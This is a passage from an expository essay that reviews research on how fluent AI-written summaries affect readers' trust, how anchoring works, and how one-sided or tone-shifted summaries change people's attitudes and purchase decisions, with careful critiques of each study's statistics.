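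The gains in credibility and trust shrank when Markowitz repeated the experiment with 250 new people and 20 pairs. Simpler texts scored 0.08 points higher on credibility and 0.07 points higher on trustworthiness, and neither difference was statistically significant. They still made their authors seem less intelligent. The first five pairs were the most extreme, so the larger set is probably a better guide to ordinary summaries, and it suggests that simple prose has little effect on trust in the author. Even the first result may be a little inflated, because the instructions asked people to judge the authors by how the summary was written.

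People did understand the simpler texts better. When they described the research in their own words, two language models graded the accounts of those who had read the GPT-4 versions as more accurate. Their scores on a multiple-choice question were also higher, but not significantly. This is a benefit, and many readers would understand only a clear summary. But the test measured whether people understood the research as the summaries presented it, not whether GPT-4 had been faithful to the papers, of which it had seen only the abstracts. Researchers who study translation usually judge fluency and faithfulness separately, and *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) warns that simplifying a difficult source can make the result less faithful to it.

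Text that is easy to read may also make people more confident in their own edits to it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited research abstracts written by either a human or an AI. Those who started from AI text were more confident in their edited versions, but most of this difference disappeared after controlling for how readable they found the abstract. When the editors didn't know who had written the original, reviewers were about as likely to accept edited AI abstracts as edited human ones. This fits the idea that ease raises confidence without raising quality. But the editors rated readability themselves, and feeling good about their edits may have led them to rate the text as more readable.

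### Fluent falsehoods

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell accurate summaries from equally polished false ones. They prepared short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, while others had the same length and tone but contained inventions, such as a fictional "Hua Dynasty" in the history of silk. The 81 participants, none of whom claimed expertise in the subjects, rated the summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Each person read one summary with no signal about its origin, one under a "Made with AI" banner, and one beside a display of how many claims had sources.

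With no signal, the false summaries averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78. The difference was not significant (p = 0.43), but that is too little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that readers could not tell truth from fabrication. Each person gave only one rating without a signal, so the comparison is between different people. If the three groups were equal in size, 54 people rated a false summary and only 27 a true one. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from people rating the false summaries about 1.7 points higher to rating the true ones about 0.7 points higher. The study had a good chance of detecting only a gap of around 1.7 points or more.

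The true and false summaries also covered different subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test every combination of subject, truth and display.

| What readers saw | Silk and matcha | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | False: 6.28 | True: 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" banner | True: 6.70 | False: 5.04 |

The quantum computing summary got the lower rating in both rows. If readers found quantum computing about 0.9 points harder to believe than silk or matcha, rated true text about 0.4 points higher than false text, and ignored the banner, three of the four averages would fit, and the fourth would be about 5.4 rather than the actual 5.04. So the differences in ratings may be due as much to the subjects as to truth or the banner.

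The study also had no badly written summaries, so it can't show that fluency caused people to believe the false ones. Some participants did describe judging by the writing. One said the texts "sound believable and well written", and another went by how the text "was worded and flowed". The experiment does show that people rated confidently worded fabrications about unfamiliar subjects above the midpoint of the scale.

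### Guessing who wrote it

Polish may affect trust indirectly, by changing who people think wrote the text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one human and one AI. They found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time, yet tended to assume the easier text was the human one. Markowitz's readers made the same mistake in both experiments. People seem to expect AI prose to be stiff or complicated, so they are less likely to suspect AI when a text reads smoothly.

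The 69 well-educated readers in the study by Akpinar and colleagues struggled in a similar way. One attributed a machine-written abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Another blamed a language model for the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in a human-written abstract.

After rating one abstract closely, these readers saw the human, machine-edited and fully machine-written versions side by side and chose a favourite. They showed no significant preference when they didn't know which was which, but 55% chose the edited version when they did. If polish alone had made that version attractive, readers should have preferred it without the labels too. They may have liked the idea of a human author with machine help at least as much as the prose.

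Trust was also higher when readers knew who had written the text, though mostly for text a human had worked on. On a scale from -2 to 2, average trust in human-written abstracts was 0.38 when readers didn't know the author and 0.78 when they knew a human had written them. For edited abstracts, the averages were 0.28 and 0.83. For fully machine-written ones, they barely differed, at 0.51 and 0.54.

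Closer reading seemed to make an abstract less attractive. People chose the version they had examined in detail only 22% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This held whether or not they knew the authors. Flaws in a text may only become visible when someone has to answer questions about it, which most readers of a summary never do.

### Why an AI label lowers trust

These findings should be weighed against people's well-documented suspicion of AI. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. For each story, some saw the original headline and others saw one that ChatGPT had written from the full article. Participants rated either the headlines' accuracy, from 1 to 6, or their own willingness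 to share them.

Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written originals. An "AI-generated" label lowered the accuracy rating of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, so people rated labelled AI headlines about as accurate as unlabelled human ones. The label also lowered ratings of human headlines when researchers wrongly applied it to them, which means people were reacting to the label rather than to something in the text.

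Altay and Gilardi didn't measure how easy the headlines were to read, so we can't be sure that polish explains the 0.23-point advantage, though it seems to. They had asked ChatGPT for an opening sentence as well as a headline, so its versions may also have contained more information. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger, because they set out to test it and found it again in their second experiment, at 0.12 points.

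Both effects are small compared with the effect of whether the headline was true. People rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, so they told true from false far better than people did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The difference probably comes from what people knew. Many would have heard something about the news stories, but hardly anyone could have known whether a "Hua Dynasty" had existed. False headlines that reach fact-checkers are also often implausible.

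In the second experiment, the suspicion depended on what people thought "AI-generated" meant. The label lowered ratings only when people read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they had no explanation and seem to have assumed something similar. It had no significant effect when they read that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style, or that AI had written a first draft from sources the journalist provided.

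### When polish wins and when suspicion wins

Polish is most likely to make readers overrate AI text when nothing reminds them that a machine may have written it. They then have little besides the prose to judge by, and prose that is easy to read tends to suggest a human author. A summary pasted into an email or a report can easily reach its reader without such a reminder.

Readers are most likely to be suspicious of AI text when it has a visible label and they believe that AI worked alone. AI summaries usually fall between AI-only and human work, because the AI writes every sentence but works from a source that people may have written, much like the draft based on a journalist's material. If readers see it that way, a label on a summary of the engineers' report might reduce their trust in it very little. No experiment here has tested this with summaries.

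Knowing that an AI wrote a text isn't enough to prevent overconfidence in it. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues overrated answers they knew came from a language model. Other cues can also raise trust in openly machine-written text. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers based on retrieved documents and asked which they trusted more. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual and technical questions, and people's trust didn't always match the answers' objective quality.

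Even when readers distrust AI text, they mainly become less confident in it whether or not it is accurate. Altay and Gilardi found that labeling headlines as AI-generated had a similar effect on true and false ones, so the label may improve the calibration of readers who are too trusting without helping them tell true headlines from false ones.

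## How does what is read first shape later reading?

Some readers open the source, but usually after they have read the summary, and the summary may affect what they find there. The classic experiments on anchoring, the pull of a first value on later judgements, used numbers. Applying their results to a first account of a document requires separate evidence, which comes from experiments on titles, reading instructions and headlines.

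### How far a number pulls an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65, even though both groups had watched the wheel produce the number.

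Order alone can have a similar effect. In the same paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the descending group and 512 in the ascending group. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so the descending group started from a higher value. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

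Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to measure the effect. A calibration group estimates a quantity without seeing any anchor. The researchers then take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as a low and a high anchor, and show each to a new group. The anchoring index compares the two new groups:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

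An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. One of Jacowitz and Kahneman's own questions was about the length of the Mississippi. With anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles, the median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index is 1,200 / 1,930, or 0.62.

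The index measures how much an anchor influences people's estimates, whether or not it makes them less accurate. The calibration group's median estimate of the Mississippi's length was 800 miles, and the river is about 2,350 miles long, so the high anchor made people more accurate.

### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich later developed this idea into the insufficient adjustment model. Someone who wants to know when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence. She knows he must have taken office later, so she tries later years until one seems plausible. Because a range of years would seem plausible, she tends to stop at the end closest to 1776.

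Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, expressed this as a formula. The distance a person has moved from the anchor after a given time is the size of each step multiplied by the number of steps she has had time for, up to the most she is willing to take. Suppose she starts at an anchor of 2,000 miles and lowers her estimate by 100 miles every two seconds, for at most five steps. She reaches 1,700 miles after six seconds and stops at 1,500 after ten. If she has to answer after six seconds, her estimate should be closer to the anchor than if she had ten.

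The other explanation, selective accessibility, is that considering an anchor makes facts that fit it easier to recall. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that people asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles test whether it is about that long. They might think about how far the United States stretches from north to south, which then comes to mind more easily when they make their own estimate.

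Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 32 students. Some said whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than a given height, either 150 or 25 metres, and then estimated its height or its width. Others answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions were about the same dimension, the high anchor produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations above those for the low anchor. When the dimensions differed, the gap was only 0.24 standard deviations. If the number alone had caused the effect, the change of dimension shouldn't have mattered. But there were only about eight students for each combination of anchor and question.

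Selective accessibility seems a more natural model for reading than adjustment along a scale, because reading depends on which parts of the source a reader notices and remembers. The two explanations also make different predictions about attempts to reduce anchoring.

| Change | Insufficient adjustment | Selective accessibility | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying people to be accurate | They move further from the anchor | Little effect | Usually little effect when the researcher supplies the anchor |
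| Warning people about anchoring | They move further from the anchor | Little effect | An early success with anchors people thought of themselves, which later researchers couldn't reproduce |
| Giving people less time | They stay closer to the anchor | No clear prediction | No effect in four recent experiments |

Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, Epley and Gilovich (2005) argued that the effect of payment depends on where the anchor comes from. Payments and warnings affected people's answers when they had thought of the anchor themselves, such as 1776 when estimating the year George Washington was elected president, but not when the researchers had supplied it. They concluded that people adjust from their own anchors, while supplied anchors work through selective accessibility,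 bringing to mind information consistent with the anchor.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offered a simpler explanation. People often don't know whether a supplied anchor is too high or too low. Someone asked whether a buffalo has 500,000 hairs might guess 520,000. If she is then offered money for accuracy, she may worry that she has already gone too far or in the wrong direction, so she has no reason to move further from the anchor. In their experiments, payment did move people further from the anchor when they were sure of the direction, whoever had supplied the anchor. They argued that both explanations could be partly right.

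If this carries over from numbers to text, telling readers of summaries to be careful may achieve little, because they don't know in which direction a summary is wrong. A reader who knows that AI summaries of research tend to broaden its conclusions, as Peters and Chin-Yee found, can at least tell which way to correct.

### How well anchoring has held up

The basic anchoring effect is easy to reproduce with the classic question format, in which people type or write a number. In the first experiment by Röseler and colleagues, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km more for rivers with high anchors than for rivers with low ones, although the two sets of rivers were about equally long.

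Anchoring seems to depend heavily on how people answer. It disappeared in the two experiments where participants marked a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number. It also seems weaker when money is involved. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who tried to repeat a well-known experiment on what people would pay for ordinary goods. They found very weak anchoring for the goods and none for lotteries.

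Anchoring may also affect people's judgements without affecting their decisions. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that irrelevant anchors had large effects on risk estimates, but treatment choices did not differ between the low and high anchors. Making doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce the anchoring effect.

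Anchoring is better supported than the explanations proposed for it. Röseler and colleagues ran four experiments, with 898 people in total, to test whether time pressure strengthens anchoring, and none found that it did. The pooled correlation was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). One possible weakness is that people in the river experiment didn't report feeling more rushed when they had less time. But in the fourth experiment, the time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, and anchoring was still no stronger.

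Röseler and colleagues also regard selective accessibility as falsified, because later researchers failed to reproduce a key result. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's later work on anchors that people come up with themselves. One found evidence against the idea that warnings help, while researchers in the other found that anchoring was robust but urged caution about the factors thought to strengthen or weaken it.

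Psychologists can reliably produce anchoring in some tasks but can't yet explain it. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict which new situations the effect will carry over to, so applying it to summaries is risky.

### An anchor before or after the facts

If first accounts do work like anchors, reading the summary second might weaken its influence. In the preprint *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (May 2026) tested the effect of order with numerical anchors. In their first experiment, 289 people made eight estimates. Some saw an anchor before background information, and others saw it afterwards. Estimates were closer to the anchor when it came first. In a second experiment with 175 people, this difference was larger when participants had to remember a six-digit number during the task instead of a two-digit one.

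The result is plausible, but the preprint has several problems. The first is its index:

preprint's index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

The averages were 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second, and a lower figure means stronger anchoring. Wu and colleagues attribute this index to Jacowitz and Kahneman, but Jacowitz and Kahneman's index rises as anchoring gets stronger, compares groups with different anchors, and doesn't use the true value. This matters because a low score on the preprint's index can reflect ignorance rather than anchoring. Suppose someone sees an anchor of 70 miles for the Mississippi, ignores it, and gives the calibration group's median of 800 miles. Her index is 730 / 2,280, or 0.32, which would indicate stronger anchoring than either average in the experiment. Ignorance probably can't explain why the two groups differed, since they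 answered the same questions, but the index is a poor guide to how strongly either group was anchored.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues report d = 0.52, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that their theory predicted, but their averages and standard deviations imply d = 0.79. They say they preregistered both experiments (recorded their plans in advance), but they provide the plans only on request, so readers can't check from the preprint whether the experiments followed them. For now, the preprint is weak evidence that order matters for numbers, and it doesn't test texts.

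### From numbers to accounts

A summary differs from a number on a wheel of fortune in two ways. It makes many statements, so no single scale can measure how far a reader has moved away from it. It is also usually informative, so it is reasonable for readers to let a mostly accurate summary affect their expectations, whereas letting a random number affect an estimate is a mistake. Readers go wrong when they also let the summary change how they interpret the evidence that ought to test it.

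Suppose the operations manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineers tested the repair at all three sites. After reading the summary, she reasonably raises this to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. She then opens the report and reads, "The repair passed its tests." The engineers could equally well have written this after testing one site or three, so she should stay at 80%. If she instead interprets the sentence in light of the summary and treats it as equally strong new evidence, she in effect counts the summary twice, and her odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%.

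Expectations can lead people to misread evidence in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which participants saw a diagnosis and a drawing for each of several imaginary patients. Participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, a link that seemed natural to them, even when the two went together less often than chance would predict. They also missed relationships that were in the data. Their expectations came from common associations, not from something they had just read.

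Bransford and Johnson (1972), in *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding*, tested the effect of telling people a passage's topic just before they heard it. The passage described washing clothes without naming the task. It began by saying that the procedure was quite simple and that the first step was to arrange things into different groups. People who learned the topic beforehand later recalled an average of 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas, compared with 2.8 for people who never learned it and 2.7 for people who learned it only after hearing the passage. The topic seems to have helped only while people were making sense of the words, so a first account can affect how readers understand a later text, as well as what they conclude from it.

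A reader's purpose can also affect which details she remembers. Pichert and Anderson (1977), in *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, gave people a story about two boys who skip school and spend the day at one boy's house. Some read it as if they were burglars and others as if they were home buyers. The "burglars" were more likely to remember details such as a coin collection, and the "buyers" ones such as a leaking roof.

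In a follow-up, *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective* (1978), Anderson and Pichert asked people to recall the story, switch to the other perspective, and recall it again without rereading it. The second time, people added details that mattered to the new perspective. They had therefore taken in at least some of the details they first left out, and only needed a reason to recall them.

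The closest parallel to a misleading summary is a misleading headline. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people complete articles under headlines that emphasised either the main point or, misleadingly, a minor one. The minor point was also in the article, so the misleading headlines changed the framing without adding false information. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly over the past year but fallen much more over the past decade, and its misleading headline mentioned only the rise.

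Misleading headlines mainly worsened readers' memory of the details in factual articles, but in opinion pieces they affected the conclusions readers drew. Readers of an article on genetically modified food were more worried about its health effects when the headline emphasised possible risks, although the article as a whole gave them less reason to worry than the headline suggested. Ecker and colleagues suggest this happens because a headline steers readers towards one interpretation, and readers then struggle to revise their first impression.

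This is better evidence about the effect of summaries than any wheel-of-fortune experiment, because participants had the whole source in front of them and the first account still affected some of their judgements. The factual articles also seem to have corrected most people's conclusions, even if their memories remained skewed. A summary might have more influence than a headline, since it is longer and seems to cover everything important, or less, since people know the two serve different purposes. The experiments with AI summaries in the next section test this more directly.

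There is little research on accounts as anchors in the strict sense. Röseler and colleagues mention an experiment by Yik, Wong and Zeng (2019) in which people judged how story characters felt, with meanings instead of numbers as anchors. Time pressure strengthened the anchoring, unlike in the four experiments with numbers, but Röseler and colleagues later note that this happened only for high anchors. Yik, Wong and Zeng also hadn't preregistered the experiment. The result is therefore only weak evidence that verbal and numerical anchoring work differently.

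### How a reader might pass over page 31

Suppose page 31 of the incident report includes the sentence "We have so far tested the repair at the northern site only." Someone who opens the report to find out whether all three sites are safe to restart will probably notice the word "only". But the operations manager has already read in the summary that the engineers "found the fault and repaired it". She may think the important question is settled and take the sentence as a detail about the engineers' schedule. If so, the summary has affected what she thinks the sentence is about, much as the topic did for Bransford and Johnson's participants.

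She may also understand the sentence but not think of it when she decides. If she reads the report as the story of a successful repair, the test results at one site are a minor detail, as the leaking roof is to a burglar. Pichert and Anderson's results suggest that she might still remember the sentence if a colleague asked whether any site remained untested. But she might not, because their participants recovered only some of the missing details and had read a short story, not a 40-page report.

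Neither outcome requires her to be careless or to trust the summary completely. She could read every page of the report and honestly say that she had checked it, but her check would be less independent than it seems, because the summary would already have shaped how she read the report. This is an inference from experiments on much shorter texts, and a manager with a serious decision to make might read more sceptically than volunteers do.

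### When reading the summary first helps

The same experiments also support reading a summary first. Knowing the topic of Bransford and Johnson's passage roughly doubled the number of ideas people remembered. The passage was deliberately obscure, so the benefit would surely be smaller for a text with a clear title and introduction. But a technical report can be nearly as obscure to someone outside the field, and a manager who knows what the report is about will understand more of it.

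A faithful summary would also direct her attention to the right part of the report. If it included the sentence "The engineers have repaired the fault at all three sites but tested the repair at only one", she would open the report looking for the tests. She would probably find page 31 sooner and pay more attention to it than a reader who started on page 1 without a summary. In Pichert and Anderson's terms, the summary would have given her the perspective suited to her decision.

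Reading a summary first can help or hinder a reader, depending on whether it emphasises what matters to her. This is hard for her to judge in advance, since she would need to know what the source contains. Reading the source before the summary would stop the summary from affecting her first reading. But Bransford and Johnson found that learning the topic afterwards was no better than never learning it, so she would also lose the summary's help while reading the source.

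## How far do AI summaries shift what readers conclude?

One-sided AI summaries can shift people's attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, even when the other side's arguments appear on the same page. When people see only the summary and it gets the source's tone wrong, their decisions can change much more. But very few studies have looked at people who read an AI summary and then the whole source, so the evidence that summaries anchor later reading still comes mostly from experiments with headlines, titles and short stories.

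### A summary among search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, each with a headline, a short extract and an invented web address. Four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. Participants could read the results but not click on them.

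About 400 people saw only the results. Four other groups of about 400 also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the same headlines and extracts, and the researchers told it to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no information to the page, but each was unfaithful because it left out one side of the argument. The experiment therefore measures how one-sided summaries affect readers, but can't show how often real search summaries are one-sided.

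Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial, and Xu and colleagues averaged the ratings into an attitude score. Participants also said how likely they were to consume it and how much they supported a policy on it. The table shows how far each group moved towards the summary's position, in standard deviations. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant on their own.

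| Outcome | Benefit summary vs none | Harm summary vs none | Top vs middle, benefit | Top vs middle, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.17 |
| Intention | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.21 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| Policy support | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.23 | −0.02 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |

Attitudes shifted by about 0.4 points on the six-point scale. If you picked one person who had seen a benefit summary and one who had seen no summary, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57 times in 100. The benefit and harm groups ended up 0.77 points apart, although they had seen the same 12 results.

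Only the harm summaries had a significant effect on intentions and policy support. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself significant, so this does not show that warnings persuade people more than promises do. For policy support, participants rated how much they favoured restrictions, and the published estimate for harm summaries is negative, which would normally mean that reading about harms reduced that support. But Xu and colleagues describe the result as a move towards the summary, so they presumably reversed the scores.

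These averages include people who ignored the summary. Only participants who said they had noticed and read it rated its usefulness, and the statistics imply that about 1,200 of the 1,608 people shown a summary did so. If the summary affected only those readers, it moved their attitudes by about a third of a standard deviation on average.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether people with a summary had simply spent longer on the page, and found no significant difference. They take this as a sign that the groups paid similar attention. But 100 words take most people 20 to 30 seconds to read. If total time really didn't rise, the people who read the summary probably spent less time on the results it was based on. The check may also have missed a difference of 20 to 30 seconds.

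Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who generally trusted AI to be accurate. For harm summaries, familiarity with the topic made little difference. Trust in AI affected how much those summaries influenced intentions and policy support, but not attitudes. Participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the summary might have influenced those ratings.

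### Why the top of the page is a poor test of anchoring

Xu and colleagues predicted that a summary would influence readers more at the top of the page, where it would act as an anchor. This held for attitudes when they tested both kinds of summary together, but not for intentions or policy support. With about 400 people per group, the experiment was likely to detect only effects of at least 0.20 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller effects of placement on intentions and policy support.

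A summary in the middle shifted attitudes more than half as much as one at the top. The shifts were about 0.2 and 0.30 to 0.35 standard deviations, respectively, assuming the comparisons with the no-summary group give both positions equal weight.

People are more likely to read a summary at the top, which may also explain the difference between top and middle without any anchoring. Suppose a benefit summary moves everyone who reads it by 0.34 standard deviations and has no effect on anyone else. If 88% of people read it at the top and 60% read it in the middle, the average shifts will be 0.30 and 0.20, as in the experiment. For the harm summaries, this explanation works only if nearly everyone read the summary at the top and only about half read it in the middle, which is less plausible, so position may have had some further effect. But the estimate of 0.17 is imprecise, and the data are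 compatible with anything from about 0.03 to 0.31. Xu and colleagues asked people whether they had read the summary, so comparing the answers by position would help settle this.

Comparing people who saw a summary with people who saw none doesn't isolate anchoring either. Someone who saw a summary of raw milk's benefits could read the same claims twice, once in the summary and once in the results, and repetition makes claims seem more true. The summary may also have offered a conclusion about a confusing page, which readers could adopt whether they saw the summary first or last.

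The experiment also could not show how a summary affects later reading of a full source, such as the operations manager's 40-page report, because the results were short extracts with no full articles to open. Xu and colleagues mention their later experiment with clickable results, which may be closer to her situation.

### How often summaries change the tone

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the models slanted their summaries because the researchers told them to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change a text's sentiment without such an instruction. Six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases, averaged across models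 and types of text.

Individual results vary widely around the average. Llama 3 8B changed the sentiment of 14.5% of the reviews, according to an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). Qwen3 4B changed the sentiment of 45.9% of the interviews, according to Alessa and colleagues in their replies to the paper's peer reviewers.

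Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. When the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 Amazon reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries, and the errors were independent, about 15% of summaries would appear to change the sentiment even if none did. That is roughly the rate for the Llama models on reviews. The real share of false alarms is surely lower, because when the model mislabels a review it will often mislabel the summary in the same way, and because some customers give stars that don't match what they write. Even so, the true rate of change is probably somewhat below 26%.

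The choice of reviews to summarise also matters. The earlier version of the paper describes the 1,000 reviews as a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they had taken the longest ones. The lengths fit the second account, averaging about 2,180 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a minimum of 790. Few Amazon customers write that much, and a long review that mixes praise with complaints is presumably harder to sum up in one tone than a short one.

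Most of the changes did not make products sound better. The earlier version breaks down the results for four of the models. When these models summarized reviews, their most common change was to turn a positive review into a neutral summary, and only about 4% of their summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

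One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison and that a change of emphasis may be reasonable editing. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers are not an option, so what matters is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a shop deciding whether to publish AI summaries of its reviews, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether AI summaries are more slanted than a colleague's. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison with expert summaries is more useful for that question.

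The rates are now mostly of historical interest because none of the six models was close to the best systems of its time. Three were small open models, and the only commercial one, GPT-3.5, was already old in 2025. But newer models were not always better. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 changed the sentiment more often than GPT-3.5 did on both reviews and interviews.

### What a wrong tone does to a decision

Alessa and colleagues added an experiment on people after the same peer reviewer pointed out that they had assumed, but not tested, that changes of tone affect decisions. They asked 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, and to say whether they would buy each product. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases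 after reading a summary, compared with 52.3% after reading an original review. Those who read summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

Alessa and colleagues say people were "32% more likely" to buy, and many readers will have seen the result reported that way. That figure appears to be the difference between 84% and 52%, which is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

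The experiment used only cases where the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* mentions this selection but opens with the claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. The experiment doesn't support such a general claim. If 4% of summaries raise the chance of a purchase by 31 points and the rest have no effect, the average rise is about 1.2 points. The models toned down praise more often than they added it, so their summaries might even have reduced sales on average.

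The experiment does show that people act on a summary's tone when they have nothing to compare it with. This is unsurprising, but the size of the effect suggests that a change of tone can be a material error even when every stated fact is correct.

The size of the gap is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The test appears to have used almost 700 choices, about ten per person, and treated them as independent. Some people are more willing than others to say they would buy things, so ten choices from each of 70 people provide less evidence than one choice from each of 700. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but the choices were hypothetical, and about half the answers were "yes" even after neutral or negative reviews.

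The summaries were also much shorter than the reviews, and probably easier to read. A third group that read faithful summaries would have shown how much of the gap came from the wrong tone and how much from brevity or polish.

Summaries can also affect real purchases. In a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, Wang, Tong and Dong (2025, *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*) found that AI summaries of hotel reviews increased purchase rates. Users also read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. The extra bookings might have come from distorted summaries, or from users being able to compare more hotels in the same time, which would be a good reason to rely on summaries. Distinguishing between these would require knowing whether guests were happier with the hotels they chose, which purchase rates don't measure.

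Live Science also reported that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when people asked about the reviews. That figure comes from a separate test in which models judged whether news stories published after their training were true, so it doesn't measure errors in summaries.

### Reading the summary and then the source

People in the purchase experiment read either a review or a summary, not both. The closest thing to a test of reading a summary before its source is a small experiment in *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, a 2026 master's thesis by Profeti and Pinzauti from the Politecnico di Milano. Its 36 participants read short explanatory articles. Some also saw an AI summary before one article, alongside another and after a third. The summaries were either a single paragraph or separate bullet points.

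People with summaries did better on multiple-choice questions, especially when the summary came first, but the summaries made no clear difference when people had to recall the article in their own words. The benefit of seeing the summary first fits Bransford and Johnson's finding that knowing a passage's topic helps only if people learn it beforehand. But timing mainly affected questions whose answers were in the summary, which gives less reason to expect that a summary will help people learn what else is in the source.

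Bullet points also made people more likely to choose tempting wrong answers, multiplying the odds by 5.93. If 10% of people who read a paragraph summary chose such an answer, about 40% of those who read bullet points would. Separate points may make it harder to remember how facts fit together or where they came from.

This evidence is only suggestive. Fewer than 36 people contributed to the comparison of timings, and the comparison of formats divided that group again, so both estimates could be far from the truth. The experiment also tested memory, not whether a misleading summary changes what people conclude from an article. Profeti and Pinzauti recommend using AI early in a task, to frame the problem. That is good advice if the summary is faithful, but if reading a summary first helps people remember it, they would presumably remember a misleading one better too.

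The claim that an AI summary biases how people read its source has had little testing. Ecker and colleagues' experiments with misleading headlines remain the best evidence for it, but those headlines mainly changed readers' conclusions about opinion pieces, and most documents people summarise at work are closer to factual articles.

### An experiment that would test it

There is a clear standard for judging whether a summary has influenced someone too much. A summary made only from a report contains no evidence that the report lacks. Once someone has read and fully understood the report, the summary should make no difference to her:

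P(all three sites are safe | report, summary) = P(all three sites are safe | report)

Readers miss things, so it can be reasonable to give a summary some weight even after reading the report. But if a misleading summary leads them to a worse decision than they would have made from the report alone, the summary has done harm and reading the report did not undo it.

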